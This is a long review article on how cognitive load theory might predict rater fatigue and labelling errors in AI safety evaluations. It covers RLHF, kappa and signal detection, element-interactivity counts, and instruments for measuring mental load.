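# Cognitive load and rater fatigue: how well Sweller's theory predicts the quality of human judgements in AI safety evaluation

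## Human raters in AI safety evaluation and how their judgements are scored

A rater is a person who labels, scores or compares the outputs of an AI system. AI developers use these judgements to train language models, to build filters that block harmful content, and to measure how often a model misbehaves. The work is repetitive and often hard. A rater reads an item, such as a model's answer to a user, checks it against written guidelines, makes a judgement, and goes on to the next. A session is one continuous stretch of this work. The quality of the labels may fall as a session goes on, and a badly designed screen may lower it further. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed to explain learning, offers one possible explanation. It holds that needless demands on working memory, the small store for what a person is currently thinking about, reduce performance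 on complex material.

### What raters do

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's preferences. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps. Raters look at samples of the model's output, often two conversations side by side, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those choices. Finally they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version the reward model gives each response a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

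P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Rater error here can be random or systematic, and systematic error does more damage. If tired raters pick the wrong response at random, equally often for every pair, all the probabilities move towards one half but the order of the responses stays the same, and more data makes up for much of the loss. If raters late in a session lean towards the shorter response, the reward model learns to favour short responses, and more data from the same raters reinforces that bias. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and that searching for text that satisfies certain constraints can lead raters to prefer evasive answers.

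Raters also label content for safety classifiers, models that sort text into safe and unsafe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama Guard as an example of a classifier trained on human labels. If a rater misses a violation, that text enters the classifier's training data labelled as safe.

In evaluations, raters score the outputs of a finished model. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Any drift in the raters' standards directly affects a figure like this.

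### How much of the work people still do

Large language models now do much of the grading. A model that scores another model's output is called an LLM judge, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this method the default for open-ended answers. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) is typical in using one small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, to score all ten of its safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts).

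No single figure gives the share of evaluation that people still do, but several counts narrow it down. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. At EMNLP, one of the largest, 256 of 381 papers on generating long texts used human evaluation in 2024, or 67 per cent. In 2025 the number rose to 376 of 912, but the share fell to 41 per cent. These figures are approximate, because language models sorted the papers and a fifth of those later checked by hand did not belong. They also cover language research in general, of which safety is a small part.

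Humans seem to do a smaller share of the scoring in safety benchmarks proper. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that the labels treated as correct typically come from an automated labeller or an LLM judge. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) coded 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Of these, 28 use fixed rules for scoring, 7 use LLM judges, 4 use a mixture of the two, and 1, AgentHarm, uses human rubrics. AgentHarm has a language model apply the rubrics that people wrote, so by that count people do the routine scoring in none of the 40.

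The remaining work for human raters is mostly checking the judgements of LLMs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common procedure in which experts rate a convenience sample, developers compare those ratings with the LLM's, and the LLM rates the rest alone if agreement passes some threshold. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three experts rated a sample of 80 examples. Their scores for final responses correlated at 0.78 with one another and at 0.82 with the LLM judges, which the paper takes as support for using the judges. In other studies, people audit labels that models have proposed. The experts in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) concentrated on items where the models disagreed, which is a sensible use of their time but can miss errors the models share. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and describes a general shift from producing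 labels to checking machine-made ones.

Rater error remains just as important as the share falls. In a validation sample of 80 items, each item is more than one per cent of the evidence that a judge works, and the judge may then score many thousands of outputs. These counts also exclude the labelling that AI companies buy for training, where large paid workforces were still rating Google's Gemini models in 2025.

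### Workloads and time limits

Some of the public information about working conditions comes from those workforces. The Guardian interviewed a Gemini rater whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15 after six months, according to a passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's previous chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task.

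Research studies tend to be smaller. Among the papers that reported the numbers, Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 items and three raters, though the largest study had 23,040 items. Expert raters can still have a heavy workload. The three psychiatrists who worked with Jafari and colleagues had a 90-minute calibration session, then each rated 360 responses on eight scales, a total of 2,880 ratings each. Even at two minutes per response, this would take each psychiatrist twelve hours.

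Session length matters most for fatigue, but it is hard to find. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 2,667 labelling tasks were reported, and found a total number of items for 86 per cent of them but any account of rater training for only 19 per cent. Studies that used raters to evaluate models reported less about the raters than studies that used them to build datasets. An item total is a poor substitute for session length, because rating 360 items over two days is a very different job from rating them over three weeks.

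### Four things that go by the name of fatigue

A rater who does worse in the third hour than in the first shows a time-on-task effect, whatever the cause. The everyday word, fatigue, does not distinguish among tiredness, boredom, habituation and satisficing.

Tiredness is a loss of capacity after sustained effort. A tired rater cannot do as well as before, even with the same effort, until they rest. A bored rater can still do the work but has stopped concentrating on it, so a more interesting batch of items might restore performance without rest.

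Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A rater who has read fifty near-identical requests for a phishing email may find the next one less alarming than the first, yet still react at full strength to a suicide threat. Habituation is therefore specific to one kind of item, whereas fatigue would affect how the rater judges every item.

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, instead of the best answer one could give. A rater in a hurry can do this from the first item. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners. They list lack of interest, attention decay and time constraints together as sources of simple mistakes. That is reasonable in a catalogue of problems, but choosing a remedy requires separating them. A break should help a tired rater but will probably do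 little for a satisficing one, who comes back to the same rate of pay and the same timer.

In practice the four causes overlap. For example, a tired rater has more reason than a fresh one to satisfice. A decline in label quality therefore can't show which cause is responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to vary rest, the task, the type of item or the pay, and see which change restores performance.

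### Agreement and accuracy

Showing that labels have got worse requires a way to measure their quality. Accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match a correct answer. Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Researchers report agreement so often mainly because it does not require a correct answer, which even experts dispute on many safety items.

Agreement between raters can be high even when their accuracy is very low. Two raters who approve every item agree completely and miss every violation. If raters drift in the same direction over a session, their agreement may even rise as their labels get worse. When the "correct" answer is the majority vote of the same raters, an accuracy score measures only how often a rater agrees with the majority.

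Raw agreement is also flattering when one label is much commoner than the other. Say two raters each judge 100 responses and each flags 10 as unsafe. They flag 4 of the same responses, each flags 6 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84. They agree on 88 items, which sounds good. Yet two people flagging a random tenth of the items would agree by luck on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

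κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had flagged half the items, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 88 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Correcting for chance agreement substantially lowers published figures. The people who coded papers for Mei and colleagues agreed on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. At the midpoint of that range, 74 per cent, kappa would be 0.48 if the clinicians found half the responses undesirable and 0.19 if they found a fifth undesirable.

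Two related statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation, are often used. Alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and to graded scales. The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. All of these statistics become unstable when one label is very rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a negative alpha on one category, which nominally means agreement worse than chance, and attributed it to the scarcity of positive cases.

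### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Even where correct answers exist, a single accuracy figure hides which kinds of error a rater makes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 items are violations. Early in a session, a rater catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 acceptable items. Late in the session, the rater catches 14 and wrongly flags 2. Accuracy falls only from 94 to 92 per cent, but missed violations triple from 2 to 6. Someone who audited only the flagged items would think the rater had improved, because the share of correct flags rises from 82 per cent (18 of 22) to 88 per cent (14 of 16).

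Signal detection theory describes raters' judgements better. It assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. The impressions from acceptable items form a bell curve, and those from violations form another of the same width, centred higher on the scale. The rater flags any item whose impression falls above some threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the rater can tell violations from acceptable items, while the threshold measures how readily the rater flags items.

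Both can be worked out from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of violations that the rater flags, here 0.90 early and 0.70 late. The false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable items that the rater flags, 0.05 early and 0.025 late. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and d-prime = z(H) − z(F):

Early: 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.93 (before rounding)

Late: 0.52 − (−1.96) = 2.48

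The threshold, measured from the centre of the acceptable items, is −z(F). It rises from 1.64 to 1.96, so the rater now needs a stronger impression before flagging an item and leans further towards "safe". Many textbooks instead measure this lean from the midpoint between the two curves, as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. By that measure it rises from 0.18 to 0.72, a larger increase, because the midpoint moved down as the curves moved closer together.

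Both the rater's sensitivity and threshold have therefore changed. With the new sensitivity and the old threshold, the rater would have caught about 16 violations, so each change accounts for roughly half of the four extra misses.

The number of flags alone could not have revealed this. It fell from 22 to 16, and quite different raters would produce the same 16:

| Rater | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Flags | d-prime | Threshold |
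|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 18 | 4 | 22 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Late in the session | 14 | 2 | 16 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Stricter threshold only | 15 | 1 | 16 | 2.92 | 2.24 |
| Poorer discrimination only | 12 | 4 | 16 | 1.90 | 1.64 |

A rater who has only adopted a stricter threshold can still tell good from bad as well as ever, and a reminder of the guidelines might be enough to correct the change. A reminder will not help if the rater's discrimination has worsened. The two problems look identical in labelling records without correct answers. Either would make the AI model under test seem safer, with the measured violation rate falling from 22 to 16 per cent while the true rate stayed at 20 per cent.

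Small samples also make the result uncertain. With only 20 violations in each batch, the standard error of the drop in d-prime is about 0.6, larger than the drop itself (0.44), so a single session like this from one rater would not establish that sensitivity had fallen.

Real traffic makes it harder still, because violations are far rarer than one in five. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random 10,000 messages would then contain about one such case, and a rater with the early false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag about 500 others. One case is too few to estimate a hit rate, so researchers have to plant known violations among the items or select material in which violations are common.

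## What cognitive load theory says and what it predicts for labelling

Researchers can measure how far a rater's sensitivity falls during a session by planting known violations among the items. To predict which raters, items and screens will show the largest falls, they need a theory of the cause. Cognitive load theory is one candidate, although Sweller built it to explain why students who solve many practice problems often learn so little from them.

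### From problem solving to a theory of memory

In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that novices learn little from solving problems because of how they search for an answer. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of working out how far a car travels if it accelerates steadily from rest for one minute and reaches a speed of 2 kilometres per minute. A student who knows no method for this works backwards from the distance, trying formulas that might connect it to the known quantities. Psychologists call this means-ends analysis. The student has to keep in mind the known quantities, the goal, the difference between them, the candidate formulas and any intermediate goals. The search often finds the right answer, but it leaves little working memory for learning to recognise this type of problem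 and the step that suits it, which the student will need for similar problems later.

Sweller's remedy was to remove the goal. A student asked only to calculate as many quantities as possible doesn't have to work out how to get closer to a particular answer, and can attend to each step. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, reports that in many experiments students learned more from goal-free problems.

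The explanation depends on the difference between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at once, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no known limit and stores schemas, which are organised pieces of knowledge that a person can bring back into working memory as a single unit. Someone with a schema for trees sees a tree without having to take in thousands of leaves and branches. Sweller and his co-authors trace the idea that this stored knowledge matters to Adriaan de Groot's 1946 research on chess, which attributed strong players' skill to the board positions they remembered and the best move for each. With enough practice, people use schemas automatically, as adults do when they read words without thinking about the letters.

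### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

The theory's measure of complexity is element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a person must hold in mind together because each affects the others. Someone memorising chemical symbols can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning the full list is difficult because it is long, but it puts little load on working memory at any moment. Solving 3x = 9 is a shorter task with a higher load, since dividing by 3 makes sense only in relation to the rest of the equation. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, count 15 interacting elements for a novice, one for each symbol in the three lines of the solution.

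Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on what the person already knows. To a fluent reader the word "interactivity" is one element, while to someone learning the alphabet it is a long row of shapes. Intrinsic load changes only if the material changes or the person learns something. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, or from what the instructions make people do, and better design can remove it. Sweller at first tied element interactivity only to intrinsic load, but by 2010 he had concluded that it also determines extraneous load, because a bad layout adds elements that a good one would not.

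The two loads add up. As Jang, Schunn and Nokes (2011) explain, they consume the same resources, and problems occur when

intrinsic load + extraneous load > working memory capacity.

Extraneous load is therefore harmless when working memory has capacity to spare. Sweller drew this conclusion in 1994, suggesting that presenting material better may make no appreciable difference when its element interactivity is low.

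In 1998 Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas treated a third type, germane load, as the load of learning itself, which filled the working memory freed by reducing extraneous load. This implied that reducing extraneous load would leave the total unchanged, but many studies found that the total fell. The 2019 version of the theory therefore leaves germane load out of the total and uses "germane" to describe the working memory resources that a person devotes to intrinsic load instead of extraneous load. Having only two types to add is convenient for labelling, where the purpose of the work is not to learn.

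### Layout, disappearing information and expertise

The split-attention effect is the theory's main finding about layout. People learn less when a page separates two sources that make sense only together, such as a geometry diagram and the steps of its solution. Chandler and Sweller tested this in two experiments in *The Split-Attention Effect as a Factor in the Design of Instruction* (1992). In the first, people learning a programming language used in engineering did better when the instructions combined the text with the diagrams. The second used research reports in psychology and education, which conventionally separate passages that refer to one another. Students who read an integrated version spent less time on it and scored higher on the test. The second experiment is closer to a rater's work because a rater also has to compare one text with another.

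Chen and colleagues counted the elements a student has to process in two layouts of a geometry problem with a two-step solution. When the steps are below the diagram, the student has to find the angle the problem asks about (2 elements), find three other angles and combine them in an equation (4), then return to the original angle and match it to one of the three (2). Most of these 8 elements come from searching. When each step is written in the right place on the diagram, the only elements left are the 2 steps.

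The split-attention effect on learning is better established than this explanation of it. In *Does Presentation Size of Instructional Materials Influence the Split-Attention Effect?*, Zhang (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which most of the studies that measured cognitive load could not confirm that split materials impose more extraneous load. Either the measures are poor or something else causes part of the effect.

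The transient-information effect occurs when material disappears, as speech and video do. Learners must remember earlier material to connect it with what comes next, which adds extraneous load. In experiments that Sweller and colleagues review, short spoken explanations of a picture worked better than written ones, but long spoken explanations worked worse. Someone rating a voice assistant's answer would face the same problem unless they could replay it or read a transcript. Written text is also effectively transient when a rater has to leave it to open another tab.

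Finally, the expertise-reversal effect limits all the others. Novices learn more from studying worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out, than from solving the same problems themselves. This advantage gradually disappears as people gain knowledge, and it can become a disadvantage. An expert already has the solution in memory, so reading it and checking it against what they know is extra work.

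### Counting the elements of one judgement

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this method of counting on the problem "a/b = c, solve for a". The equation's 5 symbols are the first five elements, and the instruction to solve for a is the sixth. The denominator b is the seventh, the idea of removing it is the eighth, and multiplying the left side by b is the ninth. They count 28 elements by the time they reach the answer, a = cb. An expert who knows the whole procedure retrieves it as 1 element. The closest published example to labelling is a task in which students learn to write a puzzle poem according to several rules. Its 14 elements are mostly the rules and the lines or words to which they apply.

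Consider a rater who has to judge the last response in the following invented conversation. The user cares for their father, who takes a strong painkiller, and has not slept for a week. A message later, the user writes that things would be easier if he did not wake up. The user then asks what dose would be dangerous. The model states the dose and does not mention where to get help. The rater's policy has five rules:

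- A: Flag a response that states a dangerous dose of a medicine.
- B: Ignore rule A if the user cares for someone who takes the medicine.
- C: Ignore rule B if the user has hinted at harming anyone.
- D: Flag a response to a user in distress that does not mention where to get help.
- E: Mark the response as severe if it breaks both A and D.

The right label is "severe". To reach it, a novice needs five facts from the conversation: the dose, the caring role, the hint of harm, the distress and the missing offer of help. The novice also needs the five rules and three links between them (B limits A, C limits B, and E combines A and D). The final label is one more element, so the intrinsic load is 5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14.

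If the policy is on another tab, each rule adds two elements, because the rater has to search for the rule while remembering a passage that is no longer on the screen. If the policy is beside the conversation, each rule adds only the search, because the passage stays visible.

A practised rater knows the policy, including how its rules combine, as a single schema, and so does not need to open the other tab. The five facts are still new because every conversation is different, so the count cannot fall to 1 as it does for the expert in algebra. If the policy is always on screen, the rater may find it easy to ignore, or may be tempted to check each rule again.

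| | Novice | Practised rater |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the conversation | 5 | 5 |
| Rules | 5 | 1 |
| Links between rules | 3 | 0 |
| Final label | 1 | 1 |
| Intrinsic load | 14 | 7 |
| Added with the policy on another tab | 10 | 0 |
| Added with the policy beside the text | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Total, policy on another tab | 24 | 7 |
| Total, policy beside the text | 19 | 7 to 12 |

Only the number of rules can be counted directly. The count of five facts assumes that the rater already knows which parts of the conversation matter, whereas a novice may keep a dozen others in mind in case they are relevant. Treating the whole policy as one schema assumes that practice has combined its rules into a single unit. The one or two elements per rule for layout are also guesses, modelled on the search steps in the geometry problem. Counting each comparison of a rule with a fact as a separate element,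 as the algebra example might suggest, would raise most of the totals.

More importantly, the rater may not have to hold all of this at once. A sensible novice would settle rules A to C first, which involves 8 elements (three rules, three facts and two links), then remember only the result while applying rule D. The peak load would then be 8, before adding any load from the layout, instead of 14. Writing down the intermediate result would help further. Chen and colleagues say something similar about worked examples, which students can study a few elements at a time.

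The count is most useful for large differences. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences in element interactivity are unlikely to show up in experiments, which is why most experiments compare extremes. Moving the policy from another tab to the side of the screen reduces the novice's count from 24 elements to 19, while practice reduces it to 7. If these guesses are roughly right, the theory predicts that experience will help much more than this change of layout.

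The counts also leave out ambiguity. The rater must decide whether the user's remark about the father not waking up hints at harm or is an exhausted carer's complaint. That decision counts as one element, though it may be the hardest part of the job. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly counted elements in well-structured tasks such as mathematics. A safety item can be difficult because the policy is unclear, and improving the screen will not make the policy clearer.

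### Five predictions

The theory predicts that judgements suffer when the loads add up to more than a rater's capacity. Suppose, for illustration only, that a rater can hold 10 elements in working memory. A simple item takes up 3 and a complex one 9. A poor layout adds 3 to either, which puts only the complex item over the limit.

1. Poor layout should hurt complex items more than simple ones. The simple item rises to 6 elements and still fits, while the complex item rises to 12 and does not. There is good support for this among learners. Chen and colleagues describe four experiments from 1994 in which Sweller and Paul Chandler taught people to use computer programs. Presentation had large effects on material with high element interactivity and none on material with low element interactivity.

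2. Guidance should help novices and can hinder practised raters. Guidance here means checklists, reminders of the rules and sample judgements with explanations. In the count above, a policy panel saves the novice 5 elements compared with another tab, but may cost the practised rater up to 5. Since people can learn to ignore a panel, the cost should be clearest when the software forces them to work through the guidance, as a compulsory checklist does.

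3. Practice should lower load. The rules become a schema and familiar steps become automatic, so raters should become faster or more accurate over a campaign of days or weeks. The benefit has a limit, because the facts of each conversation remain new. A change of policy should also bring some of the load back.

4. If effort depletes working memory, errors should grow during unbroken work on complex items and fall again after rest. Say that two hours of hard work reduce the rater's capacity from 10 elements to 7. The complex item, at 9, no longer fits even on a well-designed screen.

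5. Simple repetitive items should hardly suffer. At 3 elements they fit within the reduced capacity, and even with the poor layout they need only 6.

The original theory did not include the prediction about depletion. Sweller assumed that each person's working memory capacity was roughly constant, and that what a person could do with it changed mainly with stored knowledge. An item's complexity and layout don't change during the day, and the rater's knowledge, if anything, increases. The 1988 and 1998 versions of the theory therefore predict that performance will stay flat or improve over a working day, with no decline from fatigue.

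That changed in the 2019 restatement, where Sweller and colleagues cite experiments by Ouhao Chen and others (2018). Students who studied mathematics without breaks had less working memory capacity afterwards than students who had breaks. Sweller and colleagues conclude that the theory must discard its assumption of fixed capacity. *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory* also explains the benefit of breaks in learning by proposing that effort depletes working memory and rest restores it. How well experiments support depletion is a separate question, but cognitive load theory needs it to explain why a rater's third hour should be worse than the first. Even with depletion, the theory does not specify the rate of decline or how long a break should be.

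Comparing complex and simple items makes depletion easier to test. Boredom would probably affect labels on simple, repetitive items at least as much as labels on complex ones. If labels on simple items deteriorate as fast as those on complex items, a shortage of working memory is unlikely to be the main cause.

None of the five predictions specifies the direction of the errors. In signal detection terms, an overloaded rater should have a lower d-prime, but their threshold could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what they forget. A rater who forgets rule C will excuse the dangerous dose in the example because the user is a carer, while one who forgets rule B will wrongly flag a harmless answer to a worried user. An AI developer therefore can't work out from the theory alone whether fatigue makes a model look safer than it is.

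### Why judging is different from learning

Nearly all of the theory's evidence comes from learning experiments, in which students study some material and researchers later test what they can remember or apply. A rater only has to label each item correctly and does not have to remember it afterwards.

In Sweller's original argument, means-ends analysis imposes a heavy load and is bad for learning, but is highly efficient for reaching the goal of the problem. A student can therefore solve a problem and learn almost nothing from it. By analogy, a rater who has to look back and forth between a response and a policy might still label the response correctly, but work more slowly and remember less of it. So an experiment in which a split layout lowers scores on a later test is not direct evidence that the layout would make labels less accurate.

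There are still reasons to expect some of the theory to apply to labelling. A person can't apply rule C while judging if it has dropped out of working memory, whether or not anyone tests them on it later. Sweller also mentions research with Paul Ayres in 1990 that used the theory to predict where students make errors while solving geometry problems. Those errors happen during the task, so they are much closer to labelling errors than mistakes on a later test would be. Raters also have to learn the policy, so the theory should apply directly to their training. Models of mental workload may be a better starting point for the labelling itself, since they describe performance at work.

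Research on "desirable difficulties" makes it even harder to transfer the theory to labelling. The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term in 1994 for obstacles that slow people down while they study but improve what they remember later. Examples are spreading study over several days and having to recall an answer instead of rereading it. Pyke, Lunau and Javadi compare this idea with cognitive load theory in *Does difficulty moderate learning?* (2024). They describe a 2009 experiment by Shana Carpenter in which people learned to recall "bread" from a closely related cue, "toast", or a more distant one, "basket". Close cues led to higher scores at first, but people later remembered more of the words they had learned from distant cues.

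In that experiment, the condition with the worse immediate performance gave the better final result. In labelling, however, raters' immediate performance determines the quality of the labels. Hiding the policy so that raters have to recall its rules might be good training, but they would probably make more errors in the meantime. Those errors could be acceptable on practice items that nobody will use, but the method's success with students would not justify accepting them in a safety evaluation. It could also be a mistake to reject a layout because students learn little from it, since it might still work well for labelling.

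Pyke and colleagues propose that added difficulty helps with simple material and hurts with complex material, which would reconcile the two bodies of research. Some of the evidence fits. Most experiments on desirable difficulties use word pairs or single sentences, while cognitive load theory deals with material such as algebra. Sweller and colleagues also describe experiments in which worked examples helped students with complex mathematics, but students learned simple definitions better by producing the answer themselves. However, Pyke and colleagues drew their proposal from earlier findings and did not test it in a new experiment.

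Part of Pyke and colleagues' reasoning is about attention and could apply to raters even though they have nothing to memorise. They draw on perceptual load theory, according to which an easy task leaves more spare capacity for distractions than a demanding one. A rater working through a long run of obvious spam could therefore miss a violation because the work demands too little. Cognitive load theory does not account for such errors, because it adds loads together and treats a lighter total as never worse for performance.

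## Measuring mental load, and whether the theory can be tested

Cognitive load theory predicts errors when load exceeds a rater's capacity, so a proper test has to measure load separately from the errors. Counting the elements in a task gives an estimate in advance, but it relies on guesses about what each rater knows. Researchers can also measure load in the raters themselves by asking them about it, giving them a second task, or recording changes in their bodies.

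### What a rater would do with each instrument

The most common scale in education research is a single question, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After an item or a session, the rater reports how much mental effort they invested, on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". This takes a few seconds. Many researchers instead ask how difficult the task was and treat the answer as equivalent, but difficulty and effort can move in opposite directions. A rater who is baffled by a conversation and picks a label at random has found the item difficult but made little effort. Ratings also depend on when they are collected. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* cites research in which people's ratings at the end of a task were generally higher than the average of their ratings during it. A labelling team that switched from one rating per item to one per session could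 therefore see reported load rise even though the work had not changed.

The NASA Task Load Index has six parts: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the rater's own view of how well they did. The rater marks each on a scale with 21 gradations. The separate scores can be more informative than their average. If a new screen removes a countdown timer but moves the policy to another tab, time pressure might fall from 60 to 30 out of 100 while mental demand rises from 40 to 70, leaving the average unchanged.

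Neither scale separates the load caused by the item from the load caused by the screen. Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*, tried to separate them with ten statements that people rate from 0 to 10. Three are about the complexity of the material, three about unclear or ineffective instructions, and four about how much the activity improved the person's understanding. A version for labelling would need new wording, since a confusing screen is different from an unclear explanation. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* has statements closer to what labelling needs. One for intrinsic load is that "many things needed to be kept in mind simultaneously", and one for extraneous load is that it was "exhausting to find the important information".

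A secondary task measures load during the work. The rater labels items as usual but also presses a key whenever, say, part of the screen changes colour. If the labelling takes up more working memory, the key presses should be slower. The measure doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, but it interrupts them and adds load, so the labels from such a session should not go into a safety evaluation. To tell whether the item or the screen slowed the key presses, the experimenter has to change only one of them.

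Pupils widen during mental effort, and people cannot control this. But pupils also respond to light, as Debue and van de Leemput (2014) point out in *What does germane load mean?* A bright policy panel might therefore shrink a rater's pupils even while it increased their load. Researchers have also tried heart rate, skin conductance, blinking and brain imaging, but they have not agreed on which measure is best.

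*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (Liu, Chiossi and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these measures on work that resembles labelling short items. Twenty-nine people wore sensors while answering 48 multiple-choice questions on a website, with a 15-second countdown for half of the questions. Their pupils widened more when they reported stress, but no more for hard questions than for easy ones. Mouse movements followed difficulty better, as people paused the cursor and reversed its direction more often on hard questions. The pupil result is weaker evidence against pupil size as a measure of mental load than it appears, because many of the questions tested general knowledge, and not knowing a historical date makes a question hard without filling working memory.

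Liu and colleagues also trained models to identify, from all the signals, which of the four combinations of timer and difficulty a person faced. For people left out of the training data, the best models were right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. That is far too inaccurate for a manager to use to identify overloaded raters.

### Whether people can tell a hard item from a bad screen

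Leppink and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 56 doctoral students after a statistics lecture, then to groups of 171, 136 and 148 undergraduates after other lectures. The answers clustered into the three intended types of load. However, ratings of intrinsic and extraneous load correlated at 0.41, 0.61 and 0.25 in the three undergraduate lectures, so students who found the topic complex also tended to find the explanations unclear.

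Ratings of difficulty and poor presentation may correlate without people confusing the two. Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity*, suggest that some complex content may be impossible to present simply. They combined results from four questionnaires and found that the items within each scale were satisfactorily consistent, although the correlations between the types of load partly contradicted the theory. Whatever the reason for the correlation, a batch of harder conversations could lower raters' opinion of a good screen, so a fair comparison of two screens needs the same conversations on both.

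*Development and Validation of Two Instruments* tested the distinction more directly. In its first study, 97 students rated 24 short tasks, each of which the researchers had designed to be high or low in one type of load. A high-intrinsic task, for example, was a longer version of a puzzle about days of the week, and a high-extraneous one separated a picture from its text. About half the students first had a 30-minute lesson on the theory. These were the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

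| Type of load | Untrained: low tasks | Untrained: high tasks | Trained: low tasks | Trained: high tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 4.08 | 1.74 | 4.52 |
| Extraneous | 2.79 | 4.34 | 3.02 | 5.05 |
| Germane | 4.68 | 4.88 | 2.57 | 5.15 |

Even without training, people noticed large differences in intrinsic and extraneous load. But these comparisons show only that the rating changed for the type of load that differed. To show that people can tell the two types apart, the researchers would also have to show that extraneous ratings stayed the same when only the task's complexity changed. The untrained students' answers to all seven questions were also more consistent with one another than the researchers had expected, which suggests that a general impression of difficulty influenced every answer.

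Other attempts have had mixed results. According to Debue and van de Leemput, the developers of an earlier three-question scale concluded that it could not distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load. *Exploring cognitive load in anatomy education* used the newer questionnaire and measured how closely the answers within each scale agreed. On a measure with a maximum of 1, agreement averaged 0.81 for intrinsic load, 0.93 for extraneous load and only 0.48 for germane load. Losing the germane scale would matter little for labelling. The high figure for extraneous load is encouraging but limited evidence, because people can answer similar questions consistently and still blame the screen for difficulty that comes from the item.

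The instruments are also not interchangeable. *Comparison of the effect of 360° versus two-dimensional virtual reality video* cites correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between another questionnaire on types of load and two general measures, the Paas scale and the NASA index. Squaring those correlations shows that the questionnaire shares only 16 to 38 per cent of its variation with the general measures.

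An experiment by Leppink and colleagues suggests that the single effort question may be a poor choice for comparing screens. They had 58 new university students study a probability problem explained once in words and once in formulas. Students who saw the formulas first rated them higher on extraneous load than students who had already read the explanation in words, so the questionnaire detected a change in presentation. But the effort question correlated only with the statements about complexity. If raters respond the same way, a team that asks only about effort could miss the harm a bad layout does.

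### The charge that the theory can explain anything

Many experiments never measured load. Researchers taught two groups in different ways, found lower test scores in one, and inferred that its load had been too high. The educational researcher Ton de Jong argued in 2010 that this made the theory hard or even impossible to refute. Debue and van de Leemput illustrate the problem with a case in which total load stays the same. A researcher can explain a fall in performance by saying that extraneous load rose and left less room for learning, or an improvement by saying that extraneous load fell and germane load took its place. Either way, the researcher infers the load from the test score it is supposed to explain.

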